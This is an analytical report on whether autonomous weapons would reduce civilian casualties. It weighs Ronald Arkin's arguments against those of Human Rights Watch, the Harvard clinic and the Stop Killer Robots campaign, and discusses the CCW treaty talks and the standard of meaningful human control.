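# Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on whether autonomous weapons would reduce casualties

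## The casualty-reduction argument and the groups that oppose it

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon uses its sensors to find targets and attacks them without further human approval. Some roboticists, lawyers and governments believe that such weapons could make war less deadly for civilians. They point out that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, out of anger and by mistake, and that a machine has no life of its own to protect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known version of this argument. Its most persistent opponents are Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses by governments and armed groups; the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School (the Clinic); and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign), a coalition of non-governmental organisations. They want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons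 and regulate the rest.

The casualty-reduction argument is that states should be free to use autonomous weapons, or even ought to use them, because the weapons would kill fewer people, especially civilians, than human soldiers do. It needs three premises. The division into three is this report's own and isn't taken from either side.

1. In the same attack, a machine could harm fewer civilians than soldiers would.
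2. That advantage would survive real use, and armies could not have it with a human still deciding.
3. Fewer casualties are enough to justify the weapons.

Whether a machine could do less harm than a soldier in a given attack is largely an engineering question, and the answer may change as the technology does. Even if it could, the reduction in casualties might disappear if governments went to war more readily once their own troops were safe. The reduction would also be a poor reason for autonomy if the same sensors and software spared as many civilians while a soldier kept the final decision, because the fair comparison is with a well-equipped soldier rather than an unaided one. A person can accept all of this and still hold that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, an objection that does not depend on casualty figures.

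The groups have disputed all three premises since 2012, when Human Rights Watch and the Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. The report examined "fully autonomous weapons", the groups' term for weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, popularly called "killer robots". Much of it concerned international humanitarian law, also known as the laws of war, which limits how armies may fight. The most relevant rules here are distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Neither rule sets a maximum number of civilian deaths. An attack that kills one civilian can be unlawful even though an attack that kills ten can be lawful if its target is important enough, so a weapon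 that causes fewer deaths does not necessarily comply with the law.

Human Rights Watch and the Clinic predicted that robots would fail to follow either rule because they lack human judgment. They warned that leaders would resort to force more easily if machines did the fighting, though they called saving soldiers' lives "a laudable goal". They also thought the weapons would probably violate the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. They argued that if courts can hold no one responsible for a robot's unlawful killings, the law will deter fewer such killings. Their second objection to this lack of responsibility, that victims will get no justice, does not depend on the number of deaths.

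### The organisations and their forum

Human Rights Watch released the report on 19 November 2012 and described it as the first major publication on the subject by a non-governmental organisation. The weapons did not yet exist, but some experts cited in the report expected them within 20 to 30 years.

The Campaign formed in October 2012 and went public in London on 23 April 2013. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, says on its *About Us* page that Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. Human Rights Watch noted at the launch that several member organisations had worked for the bans on anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. That history helps explain why the Campaign demanded a treaty against a whole class of weapon. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers was the closest precedent for what the Campaign wanted because it was also pre-emptive.

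In May 2014 Human Rights Watch counted 51 member organisations from 24 countries in the Campaign. By the time of Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons annual meeting* (2019), the coalition had more than 130 organisations in 60 countries, and it now reports more than 300 in over 75 countries. This growth shows political reach, but it is not evidence that the predictions about machines are right. The three groups are also not independent sources for those predictions, since Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who works for both Human Rights Watch and the Clinic, drafted the Campaign's treaty proposal with the help of her law students.

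Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. The CCW had 125 member states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Five years of campaigning, CCW continues* (2018). Those states held their first experts' meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block a result. The talks of November 2026 ended without binding rules, according to Foulkes's *Killer robots* (2026).

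Human Rights Watch and the Clinic wrote papers for these meetings. Before the 2014 session, they published replies to twelve claims by critics of a ban. In April 2015 they published *Mind the Gap*, on who would be held accountable for a robot's unlawful killings, and in December 2016 they published *Making the Case*, a longer defence of a pre-emptive ban.

### In, on and out of the loop

*Losing Humanity* also classified robotic weapons by what the human does. People in the field still use this classification, and DiNapoli cites it in *The End of the Loop* (2026), an article on human control of military AI.

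- With a human **in the loop**, the robot can select targets and use force only on a human command. Semi-autonomous weapons, which may find and track targets by themselves but fire only when a person decides, belong here.
- With a human **on the loop**, the robot selects targets and attacks them by itself while an operator watches and can override it.
- With a human **out of the loop**, the robot does both without any human input or interaction.

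Human Rights Watch and the Clinic counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if it had no human in the loop, or if it had a human on the loop whose supervision was so limited that the weapon effectively operated without one. An override protects civilians only if the operator has the time and information to use it, and a person with two seconds to stop an attack will rarely do so. They cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and advocate of the technology, who had written that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

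This seems the right way to draw the line, since it depends on what the human can do and not on whether the console has a stop button. The drawback is that the same machine may count as fully autonomous in one operation and not in another, and the 2012 definition does not specify how much supervision is enough. The groups later tried to address that gap with the standard of meaningful human control, which requires that a human who understands the situation decide on the use of force.

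### From a ban to a ban with rules

In 2012 Human Rights Watch and the Clinic first asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law. They wanted the ban to be pre-emptive. Steve Goose, then head of Human Rights Watch's arms division, argued that countries are harder to persuade to give up a weapon once they have invested in it. At the Campaign's launch he said that a human should always be "in-the-loop" for battlefield decisions.

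The demand stayed roughly the same for more than six years, though its wording increasingly emphasised human control. In March 2019 Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, speaking for the Campaign in Geneva, still asked for a "ban treaty" against weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019).

The change came that November in Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which Docherty drafted. The proposed treaty would now apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, a much larger class than killer robots. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force and would ban systems that by their nature operate without such control. For the remaining systems, they would accept "positive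 obligations", rules on how armies design and use a weapon so that people stay in control of it.

Docherty divided meaningful human control into decision-making, technical and operational components, none of which is sufficient alone. The decision-making components require the operator to understand the surroundings and the system, including what it might pick out as a target, and to have time to deliberate. The technical components include predictability, reliability and a way to intervene after activation. The operational components limit how long the weapon runs, the area it covers and the kinds of target it can attack.

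In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), a set of questions and answers on the proposal, Docherty explained why a treaty should add rules to a ban. A ban covers weapons that are unacceptable by design, but not weapons that are acceptable in themselves but that an army could use without real control. To take an invented example, a munition that seeks out radar transmitters might be well under control for twenty minutes over open sea and beyond anyone's control after three days over a city. Banning the design would go too far, but without rules an army could still use it in the second way. Docherty added that treaty drafters cannot foresee future technology, so a general duty with rules attached would close loopholes that a list of forbidden machines would leave open. She denied that the rules would weaken the prohibition, since they would create no exceptions to it.

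Diplomacy may also have been a reason, although Docherty did not cite it as one. Many states already own weapons that react to sensors. She wrote that the treaty would be unlikely to restrict Israel's Iron Dome or the American Phalanx gun, which shoot down incoming rockets and missiles within tight limits and allow a human override. A proposal that spares such defences is easier for the states that own them to discuss.

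Her example of a forbidden system is more troublesome. She describes one too complex for its users to understand, "like those that apply force based on machine learning". Read literally, this would cover a large share of the weapons now in development, including some that their makers have tested thoroughly. *Our Policies*, Stop Killer Robots' current statement of its position, gives examples that are easier to apply, including weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit.

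The 2019 proposal suggested that the treaty "could" include a second prohibition, on systems that select and engage people, even under meaningful human control. For both this idea and the wider scope, it cited an August 2019 paper by Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British member of the Campaign, which suggests that at least part of the new approach came from his work. By July 2021 the Campaign was firmly demanding the second prohibition. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) objected to weapons that recognise a person by proxies such as weight, heat shape or movement, because they turn people into data for a machine to sort. It compared the proposed ban to the existing one on anti-personnel landmines. The ban would not necessarily cover systems that attack vehicles, even with people inside, because their sensors look for the vehicle.

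Human Rights Watch and the Clinic take the same position in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). They call for bans on autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and on those that target people, and for regulation of all others, in policing as well as war. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement Docherty delivered in Geneva on 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the CCW's draft text as it stood or in a stronger form. It wanted the prohibitions to cover systems that target people, but was willing to leave that to the negotiations.

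In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. The Campaign's director, whom Edwards quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026), said that only about a dozen oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia. A country can support a binding instrument without supporting both of the groups' bans. Some opponents of a ban would instead protect civilians by applying the existing laws of war to new systems case by case, a school of thought Cook describes in *Taming Killer Robots*.

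The revised demand treats weapons under human control differently depending on what they attack and when the human decides. A weapon that needs a person to approve each attack falls outside the Campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers only systems that can apply force for a period without further approval. The proposed treaty would therefore let an army give its soldiers the best target-recognition software available, though the 2012 worry about rubber-stamping would apply if the soldiers approved whatever the software proposed. The treaty would regulate weapons that autonomously attack objects, such as missiles, within limits that a human has set and understands, and it would ban weapons that autonomously attack people, however good the human control.

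Goose's rule that a human should always be in the loop excluded all machines that attack by themselves. The revised demand is more permissive, since it allows some of these machines to destroy objects, but it is stricter than the ban proposed in 2012, which did not cover machines that attack people under effective human supervision. Because of the revision, an advocate of the casualty-reduction argument now needs cases in which civilians are safer because a machine attacked people on its own, or because no human had meaningful control over what it attacked. Iron Dome may well save civilian lives, but it is not a counterexample to the groups' position, because they would let states keep it.

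## Whether a machine could spare civilians better than a soldier

The first premise of the casualty-reduction argument holds if a robot does less harm than the soldier it replaces, even if the robot is imperfect. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin gave six reasons to expect that robots will eventually meet this standard.

The most persuasive argument that a machine could spare civilians better than a soldier concerns self-preservation. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway and can't tell whether it is holding a rifle risks death by waiting. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can wait, move closer or let the other side fire first. Robots also feel no fear or anger. They could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. In a mixed unit they might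 report abuses by soldiers, who might then behave better. People under stress also tend to discard facts that contradict what they already believe, and robots need not do the same. Arkin thinks this tendency helped cause the American warship USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin cited a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General's Office of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq to show how much room there is to improve on troops' conduct. About 10 percent reported mistreating non-combatants, and 17 percent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. About 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely as calm ones to mistreat non-combatants.

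These numbers are troubling, but "mistreating" here meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. They don't measure how many civilians die because soldiers are angry or afraid, and how many die because of poor intelligence or a bomb with a wide blast. Removing fear and anger would help only with the first group of deaths. Arkin also cited a study of Vietnam veterans and called its figures "staggering", but the study counted men who had only seen atrocities together with men who had taken part in murder.

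### The ethical governor

A fearless robot still needs some way of knowing when not to shoot. Arkin's proposal is the "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor does not choose targets. It can block a proposed attack or change how the robot carries it out, and Human Rights Watch and the Clinic described its two steps in *Losing Humanity*:

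1. **A yes-or-no check.** The software compares the situation with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. One violation stops the attack. If there is none, the robot may proceed only if its orders require it to attack this target.
2. **A calculation.** The software estimates how likely a strike is to succeed and how much harm it would do to civilians and their property. The robot may fire only if the strike keeps that harm as low as possible in relation to the military need to hit the target.

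Arkin's laboratory tested the design on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejects release points that would damage either building and selects one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. It takes the convoy's military necessity from the mission data, which rate it on a five-point scale, and uses a table of placeholder values to determine how much civilian harm that rating can justify.

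The funeral scenario offers limited reassurance because the governor held fire under a rule protecting the cemetery as cultural property. That rule would not have applied to the same funeral in an open field. Both scenarios also omit the hardest part, identifying the enemy, which the drone has already done correctly before the governor starts work.

Arkin listed telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained, and wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA 2017), he thought that ethical software might be usable in battle in "a decade or two", or between 2027 and 2037, so his estimate gives no reason to expect a working governor yet.

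### The mother and the toy guns

Human Rights Watch and the Clinic doubted that robots would ever be able to tell fighters from civilians. In the counterinsurgency wars they had in mind, fighters often wear no uniform, and soldiers must recognise them by their conduct. The law allows an attack on a civilian who is "directly participating in hostilities", but states do not agree on what the phrase covers. The weapon would therefore have to judge what a person intends, and better cameras alone would not enable it to do that.

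The groups give the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise that she is afraid and that the children are playing, and holds fire. A robot might see only two armed individuals and a third person running towards it. The groups cited the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argued that a system without emotions cannot use its own states to predict what people will feel or do.

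That may be true, but it rules out only one way to reach the answer. A doctor can recognise a heart attack without having had one. Similarly, a machine might learn from recordings how children at play differ from gunmen. Testing could show whether it learns this well enough.

It is also unclear why the robot in the example would shoot. The soldier might fire early to protect himself, since the guns may be real, but the robot has no life to protect, and Arkin's design would make it hold fire while it was unsure. The family may be in more danger from a nervous soldier than from the robot. The groups' example is stronger if the robot guards a checkpoint with soldiers behind it, because they could die if it waited. An army that keeps losing robots may also set them to be less cautious.

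Another of their cases, which is harder for Arkin to answer, involves a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The man on the ground may be unhurt, pretending, slightly wounded or too badly wounded to fight, and in the last case the law forbids a second shot. The sentry would need to judge both his injuries and his intentions. Soldiers also get this wrong, and the groups gave no figure for how often.

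### The enemy leader and the school bus

To illustrate proportionality, the groups imagined an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, and a school bus might drive by, so the aircraft would have to keep revising its estimate of civilian harm and weighing it against the value of killing this leader at this point in the war. Thurnher, the Army lawyer, had suggested keeping autonomous weapons away from targets that turn up unexpectedly, but he thought they might suit high-value targets, for which the law tolerates more civilian harm. He had not examined targets that were both unexpected and high-value, like the leader in the city.

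A machine may well become better than a pilot at noticing the bus and recalculating who is inside the blast radius, because these tasks depend on perception and speed. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) quotes Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, who saw "no question" that weapons could be programmed to estimate the likelihood of civilian harm.

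No sensor can measure how many bystander deaths would be justified to kill a targeted leader. The usual legal standard is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future, though he thought it possible in theory. He had also called proportionality one of the hardest rules in the law of war to apply, and human commanders struggle with it too.

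People could instead do the weighing beforehand, as they do when they fill in the governor's table. Schmitt and Thurnher defended this approach, arguing that humans would still make the subjective decisions, though sometimes earlier than before. Human Rights Watch and the Clinic answered that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. A commander who sends the weapon out has to trust the manufacturer's predictions about situations nobody has foreseen.

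How convincing this answer is depends on where and for how long the weapon operates, as with the radar-seeking munition over open sea or over a city. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who also wrote a chapter for UNODA, reached a similar view from the law. The rules bind the people who plan and carry out an attack, who cannot hand their obligations to a machine. Davison focuses on whether those people can still make the judgments the law requires, which becomes doubtful if a weapon searches a wide area for a long time without supervision.

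### Fear, anger and mercy

Human Rights Watch and the Clinic accepted that the points about fear and rage "have some merit", but replied that emotion also stops people from killing. Suppose a child points a gun at a soldier. The law may permit the soldier to shoot, but a soldier who thinks of his own children might try to capture the child instead. A robot would have no such impulse. Troops have also sometimes refused to fire on their own people, which a robot would not do. The groups concluded that emotionless machines would make it harder for armies to limit civilian casualties. This claim is separate from the view that killing without compassion is wrong in itself.

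The argument depends on how strong the human restraint against killing is. The groups quoted Armin Krishnan, who wrote a book on killer robots, as saying the inhibition is so strong that "most people would rather die than kill somebody". The best-known evidence for anything like this comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian of the Second World War, who reported that only about 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen fired their weapons in a typical engagement. The groups did not cite Marshall in this part of their report. Arkin did, giving the figure as 15 percent, but he used it to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters.

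Many historians distrust the figure. Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably never collected the data. Spiller found none of the necessary statistics in Marshall's surviving notebooks, and an officer who had worked with Marshall could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. The ratio seems to be, at best, an experienced observer's guess.

Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of how soldiers treat civilians. Soldiers may hold fire because they are terrified, see nobody to shoot at, or don't want to give away their position. Some may be too merciful to shoot an enemy rifleman, but the survey from Iraq suggests that many troops had little sympathy for the civilians around them.

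Compassion also depends on the soldier seeing the victim. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't see the civilians it might hit. Both sides acknowledge this problem. The groups worried that some drone operators feel detached from killing, and Arkin wrote of "numbed killing" at long range. The argument from mercy is therefore strongest against replacing infantry who meet civilians face to face, and weak against replacing a gunner twenty kilometres away.

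Karolina Zawieska, another contributor to the UNODA volume, complained that people in this debate either take ethical conduct by humans for granted or give up on human morality altogether. Her complaint fits both the example of the soldier who spares the child and Arkin's catalogue of atrocities. Emotion leads soldiers to spare some civilians and kill others, and neither the example nor the catalogue shows which effect is larger.

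A robot without feelings might also hold fire if its designers gave it a rule about children. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues discuss hostile child soldiers, whom the law may allow a soldier to shoot, and ask whether "an alternate course of action" is available. Such a rule would reproduce the merciful act in situations its designers had foreseen. The groups' deeper objection is that war keeps producing situations the designers had not foreseen.

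### "Programmed in advance"

The groups' wording on this point has changed. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and the Clinic wrote that robots "would appear to be incapable" of following the key rules of war. In 2014 they thought it likely that the weapons "would never be capable of reliably complying". Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) says the weapons "would likely be unable to comply reliably".

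The retreat is smaller than it looks, because the 2012 sentence already contained the word "appear", and in 2016 the groups still found it "highly unlikely" that technology could ever reproduce all the human traits that the law requires. But adding "reliably" matters to the casualty-reduction argument. The first premise is false if a machine cannot tell civilians from fighters, but it may still be true if the machine is only unreliable, because soldiers are unreliable too.

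Both later papers explain the difficulty by saying that machines "must be programmed in advance". This is a fair description of the ethical governor, which applies rules that people have written, but it is much less accurate for a system that learns from examples. Such a system can often respond sensibly to a scene that matches none of its training examples, even though nobody wrote a rule for a mother or a school bus. In 2012 the roboticist Noel Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that machines with human-like intelligence would "remain science fiction" for at least a century. Today's general-purpose AI models can plausibly describe what the people in a photograph are doing, so his forecast now looks far too confident.

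Part of the objection still holds, because training also happens in advance. In his chapter for UNODA, Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, wrote that autonomous systems often beat people at a particular task but can be "brittle" and adapt badly if the context changes. With the AI of 2017, they also could not understand human intent. Scharre's example of human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly disregarded a satellite warning of an American nuclear attack because it did not fit the wider situation. If Arkin's account of the Vincennes is correct, its crew also trusted their own sense of the situation over their instruments, but they shot down an airliner. The groups later objected that users cannot understand how weapons based on machine learning work, which seems a better objection to current systems than the one about programming.

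Scharre's worry about brittleness does not commit him to a ban. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that has published his work, said in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Geneva, 2016) that it makes "little sense" to ban weapons because of what technology can't do today. CNAS asked whether the sensors that let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians could help avoid civilian casualties in war, and answered "Perhaps." It also called continued human involvement in lethal force "essential", and advised asking which decisions people should make even if they had all the technology they could imagine.

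Machines might become better than soldiers at sparing civilians, and a permanent ban would then oblige armies to use the worse method. This is a good objection to banning the weapons permanently because machines are incapable. One critic of *Losing Humanity* argued on the legal site Lawfare that the proposed ban could itself erode distinction and proportionality. But the possibility that machines will become better is not evidence that they will.

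Schmitt's observation that "[n]ot every battlespace contains civilians," which the groups quoted in 2014, shows that some uses of an autonomous weapon could be lawful. But it doesn't support the first premise, because a robot can't spare more civilians than a soldier would where there are none. Advocates of that premise need results from places where civilians and fighters are mixed together.

### How to test the premise

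A single accuracy figure would not be enough to show that a machine could spare civilians better than a soldier. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article that defends autonomous weapons against the charge of unreliability, objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure. The same objection applies to a manufacturer that advertises a single accuracy figure.

Suppose a hypothetical system recognises 90 percent of fighters and mistakes 2 percent of civilians for fighters. In a market with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it would mark 9 fighters and about 20 civilians as targets, so roughly two-thirds of its targets would be civilians. With the same error rates on a front line with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it would mark 810 fighters and 2 civilians. In practice, the error rates would probably differ between the two places, because fighters in a market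 have more reason and opportunity to look like civilians.

A fair test would put soldiers and machines in the same situations with the same information, and count both the civilians each would have harmed and the fighters each would have missed. The second count matters because a weapon that never fired would harm no civilians. Arkin's survey covered only soldiers, and the groups' examples are thought experiments, so neither can replace such a comparison.

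More recent work by Arkin and colleagues, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, begins to develop a test. They plan to run a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission, including the convoy beside the hospital, and score its conduct. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers show percentage improvements on that minimum, and added letters mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as taking extra care to spare civilians. The paper describes the method but does not report scores for any weapon.

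If it works, the method could give commanders a much better idea of whether a weapon is lawful to use. But it measures the weapon against the legal minimum, and the first premise is about soldiers, who may do better or worse than that minimum. To find out whether the machine would harm fewer civilians, the researchers would also have to test soldiers in the same simulations.

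## Whether the benefit would survive real use

Even if a machine harmed fewer civilians than soldiers did in a fair simulation, the second premise would hold only if that advantage survived real use and armies could not get it while a person still made the decisions. The United States addressed both points in a working paper on how the technology could protect civilians, written for a CCW meeting in April 2018.

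The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) argues that armies have their own reasons to want accurate weapons and to use them carefully, because indiscriminate fire wastes resources and wrecks places that somebody will have to rebuild. American commanders in Iraq, for example, tried to spare infrastructure held by terrorist groups to make reconstruction easier. This is a fair point about an army that expects to govern the territory it takes or hand it over to an ally, but it's less reassuring about one that wants to terrorise people into leaving.

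### What the machine decides in the American examples

The United States listed five ways to reduce the risk to civilians but did not say which of them require a machine to decide on an attack. The last column below shows which do.

| Benefit | Examples | Does it depend on a weapon choosing what to attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions that disable themselves | Mines and torpedoes that become harmless after use; anti-aircraft rounds that self-destruct before they land | No |
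| Awareness of civilians | AI that searches surveillance video | No |
| Better estimates of effects | Software that predicts damage around a target | No |
| Automated targeting | Guided missiles and bombs, aiming aids for guns | In a few cases |
| Less need for immediate fire in self-defence | Scout robots, detectors of incoming fire, the Phalanx gun | Only for the Phalanx |

Better damage estimates may be the most useful of these. Software already produces in minutes estimates that once took planners hours or days, and better models would help planners compare weapons, aim points and angles of attack. AI that searches video could show a commander that families are in a building, but it could also find more targets, which might increase the number of attacks.

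Troops under fire have little time to check who else is nearby. A robot that scouts ahead of a patrol gives them more time, and a detector called Boomerang uses microphones to locate the source of gunfire in less than a second. Arkin made a similar point about robots having no life to protect, but a scouting robot only has to observe.

In most of the automated targeting examples, the weapon hits something that a person has already chosen. A pilot picks the aircraft that an AMRAAM air-to-air missile will attack, and the missile's radar then guides it there. The United States also cited the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Accuracy reduces the number of bombs needed and permits smaller warheads, such as the 10-pound one on the DAGR missile. But the airmen over Thanh Hoa still chose the bridge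 and aimed the laser.

Two of the weapons do more by themselves. The Small Diameter Bomb II, still in development in 2018, can search for targets, classify them and rank them. The CBU-105 releases submunitions whose sensors search for tanks and other armoured vehicles, so nobody chooses which vehicle to hit. The United States presented it as safer for civilians than unguided submunitions, and it probably is when it works. In 2016, however, Human Rights Watch reported that the Saudi-led coalition had used the CBU-105 in civilian areas of Yemen and that some of its submunitions had failed to function as intended.

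As the United States described them, none of the listed weapons except mines picks out people to kill by itself. The United States urged states not to "stigmatize or ban" the technology, but armies could have had most of these benefits under the ban the groups were then seeking. The American concern makes more sense as a worry that a ban would cover too much. States had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon in 2018, and a broad definition might well have covered the Small Diameter Bomb II.

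### The same sensors with a person deciding

In 2016 Human Rights Watch and the Clinic responded to the claim that fully autonomous weapons would be more precise and keep soldiers out of danger by arguing that semi-autonomous weapons can track targets with comparable technology and already let their operators stay at a safe distance. Their main example was the armed drone. They acknowledged that drones have raised many concerns, but blamed these mostly on how armies use the drones.

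An advocate could excuse fully autonomous weapons in the same way. The groups answered that such weapons are dangerous however an army uses them, because no human decides whether to fire. But the two sides disagree about whether that puts more civilians in danger.

The semi-autonomous alternative is convincing if the operator has a working link and enough time. It can't offer the advantages of removing the operator, such as reacting faster than a person can or continuing after communications fail. For missile defence, the groups suggested automatic systems that follow a fixed sequence in a predictable setting. They thought more speed elsewhere could cause conflicts to "spiral rapidly out of control".

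Advocates therefore do best with cases in which waiting for a human would itself lead to civilian deaths. In one case that the groups quoted from their critics, a drone finds a mobile launcher carrying nuclear missiles, but the enemy has jammed the drone's communications link. A semi-autonomous drone would have to let the launcher go, and a city might be destroyed. The groups replied that narrow hypothetical cases do not legitimise a weapon that armies would probably use more widely.

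### From the desert to the city

Some critics of a ban would confine autonomous weapons to places where they would be unlikely to harm civilians, such as deserts and the deep sea. In response, Human Rights Watch and the Clinic pointed to the history of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Defenders of cluster munitions argued that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert. Armies went on to use them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

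The armies that did so included those of the United States, Britain and Israel, which have military lawyers and teach their soldiers the laws of war. Lawless armies are therefore unlikely to be the only ones that take autonomous weapons into cities.

The comparison has limits, because cluster munitions are designed to spread their effects over a wide area, whereas designers can restrict where an autonomous weapon fires. The American CROWS gun mount, for example, has programmable no-fire zones. The history of the Phalanx gun partly supports each side. Its use spread beyond defending US Navy ships when the Army put it on land, where rounds that miss may fall on someone. But self-destructing ammunition reduces that danger.

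The laws of war also require attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. An army that obeys this rule would not use a weapon where it performs badly, but an army that ignores the rule might. Human Rights Watch and the Clinic worried that robots would free abusive rulers from the fear that their troops might disobey. Better technology would make this problem worse, since a machine that is good at telling people apart is also good at hunting down a ruler's opponents.

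Human Rights Watch has also warned that autonomous weapons would spread to armed groups. A treaty would not stop a determined dictator or militia, but it could make the weapons harder to buy. Limiting sales would matter less if people could build the weapons from ordinary drones and freely available software.

### More attacks, each less harmful

Human Rights Watch and the Clinic expected robots to make war easier to start because fewer soldiers would die, and soldiers' deaths hurt a government politically at home. They also warned that the burden of war would shift from soldiers to civilians, who would die in wars that a government might have avoided or ended sooner if its own troops had been at risk.

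An invented example shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks a year and kills an average of one civilian per attack. Autonomous weapons cut that average by 30 percent, to 0.7, but they also make attacking safer and cheaper, so the army attacks 150 times a year. It now kills 105 civilians a year instead of 100, even though each attack kills fewer on average.

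The break-even point is 100 divided by 0.7, or about 143 attacks, a rise of 43 percent. In general, if harm per attack falls by a fraction *r*, the number of attacks must rise by *r*/(1 − *r*) to cancel the benefit. Attacks would have to double to cancel a 50 percent reduction in harm per attack, and increase tenfold to cancel a 90 percent reduction.

There is little evidence on how autonomous weapons would change either the harm per attack or the number of attacks. The American examples suggest how much harm accurate guidance can prevent, but not what additional effect letting a machine decide to attack would have. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, recommended that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. This comparison would help estimate the change in harm per attack, but not in the number of attacks.

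Armed drones are a rough guide to how many more attacks there might be. New America, a think tank in Washington, counted a handful of American drone strikes a year in Pakistan before 2008 and more than 100 in 2010. The United States would probably not have sent troops or piloted aircraft on most of those missions. But its policy also changed in those years, so the drones can't account for the whole increase.

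Those drones had human operators, which complicates the groups' argument. If war becomes easier when soldiers are safe, semi-autonomous weapons make it easier too, and the groups had listed operators' safety as an advantage of those weapons. Full autonomy mainly adds scale. An army can run only so many drones at once if a person must approve every attack, but it could send out thousands that need no approval. The groups' warning about easier wars therefore applies best to cheap weapons used in large numbers.

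More attacks would not necessarily mean more civilian deaths overall. A government might use robots to stop a massacre when it would not have risked soldiers. But the invented example includes only deaths from attacks, and an additional war would also cause hunger and disease, however accurate the weapons were.

### Judging weapons by their outcomes

CNA thought the CCW was paying too much attention to human control of "the trigger pull" and too little to how often weapons hit the wrong people. In Afghanistan, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused resulted from misidentification. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. People made these decisions, so keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee safety.

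Yet the improvement CNA described came from a change in how people planned operations, not from autonomous weapons. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan used surveillance to learn what normal civilian life looked like in an area, so soldiers had fewer judgments to make in the heat of the moment. CNA's analysis suggests that civilian casualties fell and that the missions were apparently no less effective. This supports CNA's view that much of the work of protecting civilians happens before anyone fires. It also supports the groups' position, because the force reduced the harm while people still made the decisions.

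CNA suggested using autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare, such as under water, and moving to harder missions as militaries gain experience. The groups could reasonably object that this would lead to the weapons being used in cities. But a state that followed CNA's advice would have to check the results before each step, which is a better safeguard than a promise to use the weapons only where civilians are rare.

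Obeying the rules may not be enough either. CNA cited a study in which early self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They followed the traffic rules but did not anticipate bad driving by humans. Self-driving cars have improved a great deal since then, but the early ones show that a machine can pass a rules-based test and still do badly among people.

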